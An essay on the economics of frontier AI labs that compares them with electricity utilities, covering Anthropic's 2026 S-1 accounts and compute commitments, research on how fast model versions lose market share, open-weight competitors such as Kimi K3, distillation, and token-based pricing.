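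**Redesigning the work.** Factories took 30 to 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity. At first they replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old shafts and layout, and the big gains came only when they redesigned production. The authors predicted that companies which moved their computing to the cloud and changed nothing else would also miss most of the benefit. Moving simple jobs could still be worthwhile without any redesign. In *The Cloud Imperative*, Simson Garfinkel compared a $3,250 email server for 50 people with a rented service at $6,000 a year, and recommended renting because it spared the company the cost of staff, updates and air conditioning. The authors also thought it would be difficult or impossible to run Apple's iTunes store, with its 10 million sales a day, in the cloud. That example now looks weak, because in 2016 Netflix finished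 moving the systems behind its streaming service to Amazon's cloud.

**Lock-in.** Electricity is standard enough for customers to change suppliers, and in the 1890s the rotary converter even let power companies connect systems that used different kinds of current. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors saw nothing comparable for a company whose data and software depended on one cloud. They were right about this. Carr himself wrote in 2015 that centralised data helped suppliers lock customers in, and in 2023 the European Union passed the Data Act, which obliges cloud companies to make switching easier.

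**Security.** Unlike electricity, computing involves customers' data, and regulators care where a company keeps the data and who can see them. Many companies were nervous about this in 2011, and in one survey most IT managers said they would prefer a private cloud that they ran themselves. The requirements remained, but suppliers learned to meet them, and in 2013 the CIA hired Amazon to build it a cloud.

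### What to watch for in AI

The computers that replaced time-sharing were less powerful than the shared machines, but they could handle a payroll or a spreadsheet. Open-weight models, which customers can download and run on their own hardware, might replace the frontier labs' services in the same way. For now, sharing has a large advantage. A server like DeepSeek's handled hundreds of answers at once, so a customer who bought one and asked it a single question at a time would leave almost all of it idle. That would stop mattering if the hardware became cheap enough, as it did with personal computers, and if customers had enough work that a better model would not do noticeably better. GE's accounts suggest that an early sign would be a lab earning a shrinking share of its revenue from tokens and a growing share from the software and services around them.

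A single request to an AI model is much more like electricity than a company's database is, because the customer can send it to any lab. The resemblance weakens once a lab also stores the customer's files and past conversations, or the customer builds its tools around how one model behaves. Time-sharing changed in a similar way. In 1980 customers could divide their work between suppliers to get the best price, but by 1983 Datapro found that the winners were usually the companies with the best library of programs and the most convincing field staff. For any AI customer, the useful measure of how hard it is to switch is how much it would have to move or rebuild.

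## Anthropic's accounts: who pays for the computing capacity

Insull's company in Chicago raised money from investors and used it to buy generators and cables. A frontier lab's accounts can show whether it does something similar, and Anthropic, one of the largest labs, has now published its accounts.

Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. On 26 October 2026 the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. It amended the filing on 2, 10 and 17 November, the last time in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). On 18 November Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 each, and a final prospectus replaced the drafts. The company's latest published results are still those for the quarter to 30 September.

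Like a power company, Anthropic must commit to capacity long before it knows how much it will sell. But it owns very little of that capacity, and most of its commitments are contracts to use other companies' data centres.

### Revenue and the compute bill

The research firm Sacra's profile *Anthropic* gives the company's revenue for each quarter of 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the compute bill for the first half of the year, and subtracting the second quarter's bill gives the first quarter's.

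| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $4.7bn | $3.4bn | $1.40 | –$1.7bn |
| April–June | $11.6bn | $5.6bn | $2.08 | +$1.0bn |
| July–September | $17.0bn | $9.9bn | $1.72 | –$0.6bn |

Anthropic tracks the ratio in the fourth column and calls it compute efficiency. At the end of 2025 it was still below 0.7, so the company was spending more on compute than it took in from customers. The ratio then tripled in two quarters. It fell in the third quarter because the compute bill grew by 77 per cent while revenue grew by 47 per cent.

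Sacra warns against reading the ratio as a profit margin on tokens, because the compute bill includes the cost of training future models as well as answering customers. The ratio also leaves out staff and every other expense.

Anthropic's net loss is even more misleading. Of the $104 billion it lost in the first nine months, $94 billion was a change in the value of financing instruments, mainly convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the shares it owed those investors. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the same period.

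In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and that its spending has since reached close to $40 billion a year, at the third-quarter rate. No electricity company has seen its costs grow this fast. He finds that OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year.

### Renting the plant

Anthropic spends little of this money on buildings and machines that it owns, whereas a utility would spend most of it that way. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found that the company's capital spending in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million, or 3 per cent of revenue. The accounts show compute and infrastructure expense more than 18 times as large.

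Cloud companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft build most of the plant. They buy the chips, put up the data centres and arrange the power, and Anthropic signs contracts to use them for years. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, sets out the three largest cloud companies' terms as they stood on 2 November:

| Supplier | Minimum payment | Period | If Anthropic needs less |
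|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3bn | April 2026 – July 2033 | It pays the difference |
| Amazon | $110.0bn | May 2026 – April 2036 | It pays the difference |
| Microsoft | $44.9bn | November 2026 – June 2033 | It can cancel only capacity that Microsoft has not delivered, or if Microsoft breaks the contract |

Anthropic's closest equivalent in electricity is a power retailer. Where the law has separated power stations from wires, a company can sell electricity to households without generating any itself. It buys power in advance under long contracts, sells it by the unit, and has to pay for the power it contracted even if its customers use less than expected. Anthropic buys computing in much the same way and sells it by the token.

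An electricity retailer resells the power it buys, and its rivals can buy identical power. Anthropic, however, uses rented chips to run a model that nobody else has. Its margin depends on how much better customers think that model is than competing models, so it can earn far more than a power retailer but can also lose its advantage much faster.

Some of its contracts are easier to end. When SpaceX first disclosed its deal with Anthropic in May, it expected Anthropic to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either company could end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By October the two had signed further deals, for up to $120.5 billion in all. Tully looked at seven of Anthropic's infrastructure contracts, worth $630 billion, and found that 70 per cent of their value was non-cancellable.

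Anthropic's relations with its suppliers are also more complicated than an electricity retailer's usually are. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's competitors, investors and customers as well as its suppliers. Anthropic warned in the filing that they could put their own need for chips ahead of Anthropic's. Cape Fear Advisors found that Amazon has also agreed to lend to Anthropic, under a credit facility that opens as Amazon delivers computing capacity. This is similar to a generator lending a retailer the money to buy its power. Anthropic spent years building software that moves work between different makes of chip in different companies' data centres, which limits its dependence on any one supplier.

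Anthropic is now taking on more of the data-centre equipment itself. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, partners will provide the land, buildings and power and run the data centres, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment. Forlini reports rent of $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. In some cases, according to Tully, Anthropic will buy the chips and pay to equip the building. He puts chips and other equipment at around 80 per cent of a data centre's cost. Anthropic is therefore taking on the assets that go out of date soonest, while its partners keep the buildings and power connections, which most resemble a utility's assets. Anthropic's capital spending is likely to be much higher in future accounts.

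### Google, OpenAI and the cloud companies

Of the frontier labs, Google looks the most like a traditional electricity company. It designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and trains and runs its Gemini models in its own data centres. It also rents capacity to Anthropic, much as a utility might sell wholesale power to a rival. In February 2026 Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors to expect $175–185 billion of capital spending that year, and Amazon forecast about $200 billion. By June, even Google was planning to raise $80 billion of outside money for its AI build-out, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

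Anthropic's minimum payments to Google and Amazon average about $27.5 billion a year, around 7 per cent of what the two planned to spend in 2026. The cloud companies therefore rely on many other customers. Amazon's cloud business had about $578 billion of signed orders at the end of September, and Anthropic's minimum payments account for 19 per cent of them. Even OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimates.

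OpenAI is closer to Anthropic's position, because it too rents much of its compute. In November 2025 Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, a total that combined firm contracts with looser agreements. *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in a funding round that closed in March 2026. OpenAI is not yet publicly traded, so outsiders cannot see how much of the $1.4 trillion it would owe if its sales fell short.

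### Serving customers and training models

Much of Anthropic's compute spending goes into models that customers can't buy yet, whereas a power company's costs go into supplying its current customers. Press reports of how Anthropic's spending is split need careful interpretation.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, and that the "computing and infrastructure costs" of research were $9.7 billion. These add up to $12.1 billion, but Anthropic's total compute and infrastructure bill for the period was $8.9 billion, so at least one of the two figures must include other costs.

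The $9.7 billion is most likely the company's entire research and development expense, including researchers' pay. The rest of the accounts are consistent with this. Revenue was $16.3 billion and the operating loss was $0.7 billion, so operating costs were about $17.0 billion. Subtracting $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for research leaves $4.9 billion for sales, administration and everything else, which is plausible.

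Even if the whole $2.4 billion spent on serving customers was compute, another $6.5 billion of compute, or 73 per cent of the total, went on other things. Most of that was presumably research, although some may have been inference for free users of Claude.

For each dollar of revenue, Anthropic spent about 15 cents serving customers and 40 cents on other compute. It charged far more for its tokens than they cost to produce and put most of the difference into new models. Before the filing, Epoch AI had estimated that Anthropic's 2025 compute cost $4.1 billion for research and $2.7 billion for inference, so research took about 60 per cent. Research's share may have grown since then, but Epoch AI's categories may not match the company's.

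American accounting rules require companies to record nearly all research spending as an expense in the period when they do the research. If a power company spends $6 billion on a station that will last 30 years, it records a $6 billion asset and deducts $200 million of depreciation from its profits each year. A lab that spends $6 billion on training deducts the whole amount immediately and records no asset, even if the model brings in money for another year or two.

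Under the rate-of-return regulation used for utilities, a company earns its profit on its capital base, and Anthropic has hardly any. A 7 per cent return on the $482 million it invested in the first half would be $34 million a year. Its operating profit for the third quarter alone was about $2.5 billion, excluding share-based pay and charitable donations. Regulators generally let a utility recover the cost of power it buys from others without adding a profit, so rented data centres would not raise the profit Anthropic was allowed. To allow a larger profit, a regulator would have to treat trained models as capital and decide how long each one lasts.

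Research has one advantage over a utility's ordinary load, which is that a lab can choose when to do it. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic schedules training around its customers' busiest hours. Training uses capacity that would otherwise stand idle, as night-time ice making did for Insull, but the lab is its own customer and earns revenue from the work only later.

### The $5 billion of short-term capacity

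Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The company attributed the loss mainly to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations and $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term commitments, in an explanation quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

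Some reports treated the $5.0 billion as an extra charge. Anthropic's wording suggests that it was the full price of the short-term capacity, or about half of the quarter's compute bill. The company said only that such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than it pays under its long contracts. If the premium is p, the extra cost is:

extra cost = $5.0 billion × p ÷ (1 + p)

At a premium of 50 per cent, Anthropic paid about $1.7 billion more than it would have under long contracts. At 13 per cent, it paid about $570 million more, which would by itself account for the operating loss. Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made a profit at either premium.

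Anthropic was short of computing capacity because it has to order so early. It usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and demand was higher than it had expected (Deutscher 2026, *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*). Capacity can also arrive late. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the chips it was renting from other companies were behind schedule.

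Electricity companies meet this problem on very cold or hot days, when they buy power from neighbours at prices well above their usual cost because they have to keep supplying their customers. Anthropic could have limited its customers' use instead of paying extra for chips. Axios reported that it did cap use at peak hours earlier in the year, and that OpenAI then said it would double its own limits. Paying extra for chips kept customers whom a competitor was trying to win.

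Long contracts are cheaper because a supplier with a guaranteed buyer for seven years takes less risk and can raise money against the contract, just as Insull could borrow more cheaply with a protected territory. Anthropic says it will replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as Anthropic Direct data centres open. That would raise its profits if demand held up, but leave it owing more if demand fell.

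### What it owes and what customers owe it

Press reports of Anthropic's compute commitments range from $475 billion to more than $900 billion. The lower totals come from the October filing, and some count cloud contracts but not leases for chips. On 2 November the company put its combined purchase and lease commitments at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months of 30 September.

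Eight days later it raised the total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion was due within 12 months and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, with nearly all of the rest falling between 2031 and 2045. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's compute bill would be about $39 billion a year. The $70.7 billion is nearly 80 per cent more than that, and Anthropic must pay it even if its sales don't grow.

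Anthropic's customers have promised it much less than it owes its suppliers. At the end of September, signed contracts guaranteed $13.8 billion of revenue that Anthropic had not yet earned, up from $10.8 billion in June. That is about 20 cents for every dollar it owed suppliers over the next 12 months, and some of it may take longer than 12 months to arrive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) adds that when Anthropic can count much of this revenue depends on when customers use the service.

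Anthropic earned more than the $13.8 billion in the third quarter alone, so that figure is not a forecast of sales. Usage fees made up 79 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, and subscriptions 21 per cent. The five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue. Sacra puts net revenue retention at about 900 per cent, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. But according to Kahn, many customers can use less or leave with little or no notice.

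An electricity retailer's customers can leave too, but most of them need about as much power next year as they did this year. Anthropic's commitments depend on sales of a product that businesses have been buying in quantity for only a couple of years. In some cases it can pass the risk on to large customers, and it has been offering them cheaper tokens in return for a guaranteed minimum purchase over several years. The Lake Street Elevated accepted a similar bargain from Insull.

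### Whether growth will cover it

Anthropic needs to grow enough to cover about $93 billion in the 12 months to September 2027. Of this, $70.7 billion is due to suppliers. The other $22.6 billion is for operating costs other than compute, estimated by annualizing the third-quarter figure of about $5.7 billion, which excludes the donation charges.

| Revenue change each quarter | Revenue over the 12 months | After $93bn of costs |
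|---|---|---|
| +47% (as in the third quarter) | $195bn | +$101bn |
| +13% | $93bn | about zero |
| No change | $68bn | –$26bn |
| –10% | $52bn | –$41bn |

The top row is too optimistic, because a company growing that fast would have to hire more people and rent more chips than its contracts require. But growth of about 13 per cent a quarter would be enough, and Anthropic's growth has been well above that. Sacra estimates that its annualised revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by 12) rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October.

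Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the accounts favourably. He points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. He attributes the slower third quarter partly to models that customers liked less than earlier ones, and expects growth to pick up and the company to need more compute than it has signed for. The IPO and private placement have since strengthened its position, raising $119.5 billion gross, of which about $2 billion went to existing shareholders who were selling (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*, 2026).

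With that money, Anthropic could survive a long stall in revenue growth. Its commitments average about $117 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030. If revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate and other costs did not change, Anthropic would be short by about $72 billion a year in that period. Its cash and short-term investments, including the proceeds of the sale, would last until late 2030. If revenue dropped by a third and stayed there, they would run out about a year earlier. They would last longer if suppliers renegotiated, and suppliers might well accept lower payments rather than let Anthropic go bankrupt.

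Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a conference in December 2025 that buying too little capacity would send customers to competitors and buying too much could leave the company unable to pay for it. He said he planned for growth near the 10th percentile, a level he thought the company had only about a one in ten chance of falling below. Axios reported in April that he would rather lose some customers in the short term than buy too much capacity.

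That rule is cautious, but how safe it makes the company depends on the forecast behind it. Amodei was describing much smaller commitments than Anthropic has since made. According to Deutscher, the company's purchase commitments, excluding leases, grew from $55 billion to about $314 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

The unfavourable reading starts with revenue growth, which slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the two quarters, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). In its filing, Anthropic said it expected growth to keep slowing and that it had to expand "rapidly" to meet its commitments. On the figures above, it needs revenue averaging about $140 billion a year from late 2027 to 2030, about twice its third-quarter rate,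 and it would have to earn this while competitors cut their prices.

A company with too much capacity can try to sublet it, where its contracts allow, or use it to train models. Subletting works if the excess is specific to Anthropic, because another lab would want the chips. If businesses in general had cut back on AI, every lab would be trying to sublet at once. Training would keep the chips in use but bring in no money until the new models sold.

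American gas pipeline companies had a similar problem in the 1980s. They had signed contracts to pay for gas whether or not they took it, and then demand and prices fell. Columbia Gas, one of the largest, filed for bankruptcy in 1991 because of contracts to buy gas at more than the market price. An electricity monopoly is better protected. If its sales fall, it can ask its regulator to let it charge more for each unit, and most of its customers cannot switch to another supplier. Anthropic's customers, by contrast, could send their next request to OpenAI or Google.

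## How fast a frontier model loses its value

Some of Anthropic's contracts require it to pay for computing capacity until 2045. Each model it runs on that capacity will earn money for a much shorter time. A trained model does not wear out, but its customers leave when they find a better one.

In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) measured how quickly users leave a model. They used data from OpenRouter, the service that Karpathy compared to a transfer switch, which publishes how many tokens each model processes.

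### A version's first year

Depreciation is the fall in an asset's value as it ages. A power station depreciates because its parts wear out and because better stations appear. A model doesn't wear out, so it depreciates only because better models appear, and researchers could measure that effect by tracking what each model earned.

They treated every released version as a separate asset, because a developer normally leaves a version unchanged and sells the improved model under a new name. From archived copies of OpenRouter's rankings they rebuilt the weekly sales of 358 versions from 41 developers, between February 2024 and October 2026. Prices and test scores came from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates models. For each version and week they calculated:

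revenue = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price)

They then divided this by the revenue of all paid versions on OpenRouter to see whether the model was keeping up with the market. Weekly traffic there grew from 12 billion to 164 trillion tokens over the period, so a model could earn more money even while most customers chose other models.

The main results cover 62 frontier versions, meaning those that scored in the top tenth of available models when they went on sale. The researchers counted from the fourth week, to give customers time to start using a new version. The median frontier version lost half its revenue share in the next 12 weeks and three quarters in 20. After a year it had about 4 per cent of its fourth-week share left.

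Their central estimate is a continuous rate of loss of 3.2 a year:

share remaining after t years = e^(−3.2 × t)

After one year this gives 0.04, a loss of 96 per cent. With other measures of the rate, the loss is between 91 and 97 per cent.

Frontier versions lost share fastest in programming, which makes up half of the traffic that OpenRouter classifies by use. A frontier version's share of programming traffic halved in nine weeks. Its share of role-play traffic took 29 weeks to halve, and its share of translation traffic showed no decline during the first year. One likely reason is that a programming tool that fails on a hard task can waste hours of work, while a slightly better translation may not be worth the trouble of switching.

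### Where the customers go

Zhang and colleagues examined four leading versions. Each faced between 48 and 74 comparable releases from other developers over its life, or more than one a fortnight. Newer versions from other developers took about four fifths of the share that a frontier version lost in its first year. The developer's own newer versions took between a tenth and a third, depending on how interchangeable customers consider a developer's models. Price changes on older models accounted for almost none of the loss, because developers keep selling those models and rarely change their prices.

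The four-fifths figure depends on a reference group of older models whose appeal the researchers assume to be constant. The figure is between 76 and 90 per cent for most reasonable choices of group. It falls to 53 per cent if the group contains only models at least a year old, but few such models existed early in the period.

The researchers also derived a formula for the rate of loss:

rate of loss = θ × (1 − s) × g

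Here θ measures how strongly customers respond to quality, s is the version's own share of the market, and g is how fast the best models improve each year. They estimate θ at 2.74, so a model that scores one standard deviation higher than another on tests gets about 15 times the share, other things being equal. With s at 1.6 per cent and g at 1.03 standard deviations a year, the rate is 2.78. Their separate count of where customers went gives a similar rate, 2.56. If the frontier improved half as fast, a version would still lose about 75 per cent of its share in a year, according to the formula.

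Customers do not all move to a new model at once, because they have to test it on their own work. Half of the response to a new release happens within about five and a half weeks, whereas a transfer switch changes a building's electricity supply in seconds.

Over the first half-year, the decline came from applications shifting their usage to other models, rather than from applications built on older models losing business to those built on newer ones. In data the researchers collected on 277 applications, frontier versions lost about 5 per cent of their share a week inside the applications that used them, against about 7 per cent on OpenRouter as a whole. Replacement within applications accounted for 116 per cent of the total decline over the half-year. The figure exceeds 100 because applications that relied on older models grew slightly faster than the rest, which offset some of the loss.

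The true loss inside applications is probably faster than measured, because OpenRouter shows only each application's ten most-used models and a version disappears from the data once it falls out of the ten. A new frontier version typically reached an application's top ten within a week of arriving on OpenRouter, so winning a popular application as a customer gives a lab little protection.

### Customers who can leave

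OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers who chose a service that makes switching easy. The data do not cover large companies with negotiated contracts or the labs' own products, such as ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues expect companies that have tested and approved one model to switch more slowly. They do not expect this of people using the labs' own products, because a lab usually moves those users to a new model as soon as it releases one.

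A model's revenue also falls less than its market share when the market is growing. For example, a model with 10 per cent of a $100 million annual market earns $10 million a year. If the market grows twelvefold while the model's share falls to 0.8 per cent, it still earns $9.6 million. Something similar happened on OpenRouter, where the median frontier version still on sale after a year earned only 8 per cent less than at the start. But OpenRouter's sales grew unusually fast. If they had grown only as fast as the largest labs' revenue, the median version's revenue would have fallen by 67 to 78 per cent.

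The study reports two other limits. Its estimate of how customers respond to price is uncertain because it had no experiment that changed prices at random. It also concludes that labs invest less in better models than would be best for society, because customers gain more from an improvement than the lab can charge them for, but this assumes that competitors would not change their own plans in response.

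### Thirty years, five years, one year

American regulators license a nuclear power station for 40 years at first and can extend the licence by 20 years at a time. Planners commonly assume a life of about 30 years for a gas-fired station.

Zhang and colleagues collected the periods over which companies spread the cost of AI chips and servers in their accounts. Microsoft, Alphabet and the data-centre company CoreWeave use six years, and Meta uses five and a half. In 2025, Amazon shortened the period to five years for part of its fleet, citing the pace of progress in AI.

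Investors dispute these figures. In November 2025 Michael Burry, known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, argued that chips with a two- to three-year product cycle should not be depreciated over so many years. He estimated that the big cloud companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years, which matches how long the chips stay in use, and that chips it launched in 2020 were still heavily used.

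The SemiAnalysis figures for DeepSeek's R1 partly support Burry, since a newer Nvidia system ran that model at about a seventh of the older chip's cost. But old chips keep earning money as long as customers cannot get enough new ones, and Anthropic was paying extra for short-term capacity as recently as the third quarter of 2026. A six-year life will be much harder to justify if the shortage ends.

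Models last the shortest time. Developers stop serving a model after a median of 16 months. They typically announce its retirement 11 months after release, when it has about 2.5 per cent of its peak share and has earned 88 per cent of its lifetime revenue on OpenRouter.

The table spreads $1 billion evenly over the lifetime of each kind of asset. The last column adds the 7 per cent return from the earlier example of a regulated utility.

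| Asset | Life | Yearly charge | First-year charge with a 7% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power station | 30 years | $33m | $103m |
| AI chips and servers | 5 years | $200m | $270m |
| Model | 1 year | $1,000m | $1,070m |

Even the last row understates how quickly a model loses value, because most of the loss comes early. At a rate of 3.2 a year, a $1 billion model would lose about $551 million in the first three months, $247 million in the next three, and then $111 million and $50 million in the two quarters after that. American accounting rules, which make a lab deduct its training costs immediately, are therefore close to right for a single version of a model.

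Zhang and colleagues calculate that, to repay its training cost at a 60 per cent margin, a version must reach annual sales of about three times that cost within a month or so of launch. A $1 billion training run would need sales of roughly $3 billion a year. The largest labs can reach that. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, although several models shared the revenue. In *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, Hao and Merrill (2026) calculated how much a lab with no competitors should spend on training. Even for such a lab, the current growth in spending maximises profit only if what customers will pay rises almost in proportion to a model's quality.

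### Kimi K3 and the private generator

A lab also competes with models that customers can run without it. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Artificial Analysis (2026) rated it about equal to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions within three days because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand.

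Moonshot published K3's weights, the numbers that make up the model, on 27 July, and anyone with enough hardware could then run it. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, Willison (2026) found seven suppliers offering it on OpenRouter that day. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. An electricity company that ran short of power could not solve the problem by giving away its power station, because only one owner can run a power station.

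Under K3's licence, a business that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its group has revenue above $20 million over 12 months. Moonshot can therefore ask large hosting companies for a share of their income. A company that runs K3 only for its own staff faces fewer restrictions, much like a Chicago hotel with its own generator.

K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes. A server like DeepSeek's, with eight H800 chips, has 640 gigabytes of fast memory, so a customer would need at least three servers just to hold the model. At $2 per chip per hour, the rent comes to $48 an hour, or about $420,000 a year. Moonshot sells 3.2 million output tokens for $48, so, ignoring input tokens, renting the servers is cheaper only if the customer uses more than that in an average hour, including nights and weekends.

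Few companies have that much steady work. Some will run the model themselves anyway, to keep their data in-house or to avoid depending on a foreign supplier. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) points out that governments as well as companies can adapt K3 and run it on their own systems. A customer that runs its own copy can also keep using it for as long as it likes, even if the developer retires the model.

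Earlier open models were less of a threat to frontier labs. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, but that K3 and GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's fortune.

### Learning from a competitor's answers

A developer can also shorten a competitor's lead through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The developer sends many questions to a strong model, known as the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, to produce similar answers. With access to the teacher's weights, the developer can also train the student to match the probability that the teacher gives to each possible next token, which gives the student more information than the answers alone. A customer using an API usually sees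 only the text.

Labs distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. They generally forbid customers to distil these models into competing products, but the ban is hard to enforce because the customers' questions can look like ordinary use. Buying the answers also costs little compared with the research behind the original model. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, would cost $30,000.

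A kilowatt-hour contains no information about how to build a power station, and the customer uses it up. A competitor who wants an equally good station has to buy the land, turbines and generators. But a lab's answers remain on the customer's computer, and each one is an example of what the lab's model can do. The lab can hide some of what its model produces, but not the answers it sells. When OpenAI launched its first reasoning model in 2024, it hid the full reasoning from customers, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

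Distillation has limits too. The student model still needs its own basic training and the chips to do it, and it learns little about subjects the teacher refuses to answer questions on. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, judged K3 "somewhat distilled" and expected it to do better on tests than in practice. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why K3 was weak at hacking. British and American government testers gave K3 a simulated 32-step attack on a company network (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 completed 17 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that difference comes from distillation and how much from Moonshot's smaller budget or different priorities.

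### How far behind the open models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open and closed models on 3 December 2026. He took each open model's score on a broad set of tests and found the first day a closed model on public sale had reached that score. The best open model, K3's successor Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. K3 had been 95 days behind when Moonshot released its weights. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

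Epoch AI, using a different combination of tests, found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026. The gap is wider for some kinds of work, such as hacking. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the best open model more than half a year behind in that area. The gap may also be wider on tests that developers have not seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 sets of tests, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Three to four months is a fair estimate for broad public tests, but it is probably too short for difficult work in practice.

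At Zhang and colleagues' rate of loss, a frontier version loses about 40 per cent of its share in its first 93 days on sale. Even if every closed developer stopped improving its models, their formula suggests that each would still lose about 41 per cent of its share in a year to open models and other alternatives. The yearly loss rises to about 66 per cent after allowing for the gap in quality between the best open and closed models, which roughly halved between early 2024 and spring 2026. Both yearly figures are rough, because the alternatives also include free services and small models that the researchers could not identify.

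### What one model leaves to the next

A one-year charge treats each model as a separate investment, but labs reuse earlier work. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with further training. A lab can release several versions from one expensive starting model. It also keeps the methods, software, customers and data it gained along the way. If these last, spending on a model is partly an investment in its successors.

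Zhang and colleagues tested whether the knowledge lasts. They found 47 occasions when a developer's own release clearly improved its position against the leading developers, and tracked its lead afterwards. The lead averaged 0.51 standard deviations at first, 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after a year. From this and similar estimates, they conclude that a developer's advantage shrinks by about 39 to 50 per cent a year. This is much slower than a single version loses value, but faster than a chip does. The estimate is imprecise, and a yearly loss of 20 or 70 per cent would also fit the data.

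The evidence on customers is more favourable. Anthropic earned more on OpenRouter than any other developer in 106 of 116 weeks, even though its customers could leave at any time and kept abandoning its older models. In early 2025 Claude 3.5 Sonnet took more than 80 per cent of all paid revenue there. It lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release, but some of the revenue moved to another Anthropic model. Anthropic kept these customers by continuing to release new models, and the formula implies that a developer that stopped would lose about 87 per cent of its share in a year.

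Customer data seems to matter least. Moonshot came within about three months of the leaders with far fewer users than OpenAI or Google, which supports Goldstein and Salib on this point.

If half of a $1 billion budget goes to a model version and half to lasting knowledge, about $20 million of the first half and $275 million of the second are left after a year, a loss of roughly $705 million. If nine tenths of the budget goes to knowledge, the loss is still about $500 million, or 15 times the yearly charge on the power station. The reply is right that a lab keeps something from each model, but the yearly cost of staying at the frontier is still far above a utility's.

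The researchers made a similar calculation for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, using estimates of what each spent on computing for research. After paying to run its models, neither company earned enough to cover that research's yearly loss of value, however the researchers divided the spending between versions and knowledge. No lab publishes that division. OpenAI would have earned more than enough without the cost of serving its free users. Anthropic's revenue has since grown several times over, so the result for 2026 could be quite different.

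## A bill in tokens

A model loses most of its customers within a year, so a lab has to earn revenue from it quickly. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage fees, which it calculates by counting tokens. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, a token is roughly four characters, or three quarters of an English word. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, longer than *War and Peace*.

### One session with a coding agent

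A coding agent is a program that gives a model a task, such as fixing a bug, and lets it open files, run tests and edit code until it finishes. The model keeps nothing from one step to the next, so the agent resends the whole conversation each time, with the latest file or test result at the end. If each step adds about 10,500 tokens, the agent has sent about 2 million tokens after 19 steps, of which only about 200,000 were new text.

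Suppose the model also writes 50,000 tokens. On 4 October 2026, Anthropic charged $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, the model it recommends for most work. At those prices, the session would cost $9, including $8 for reading.

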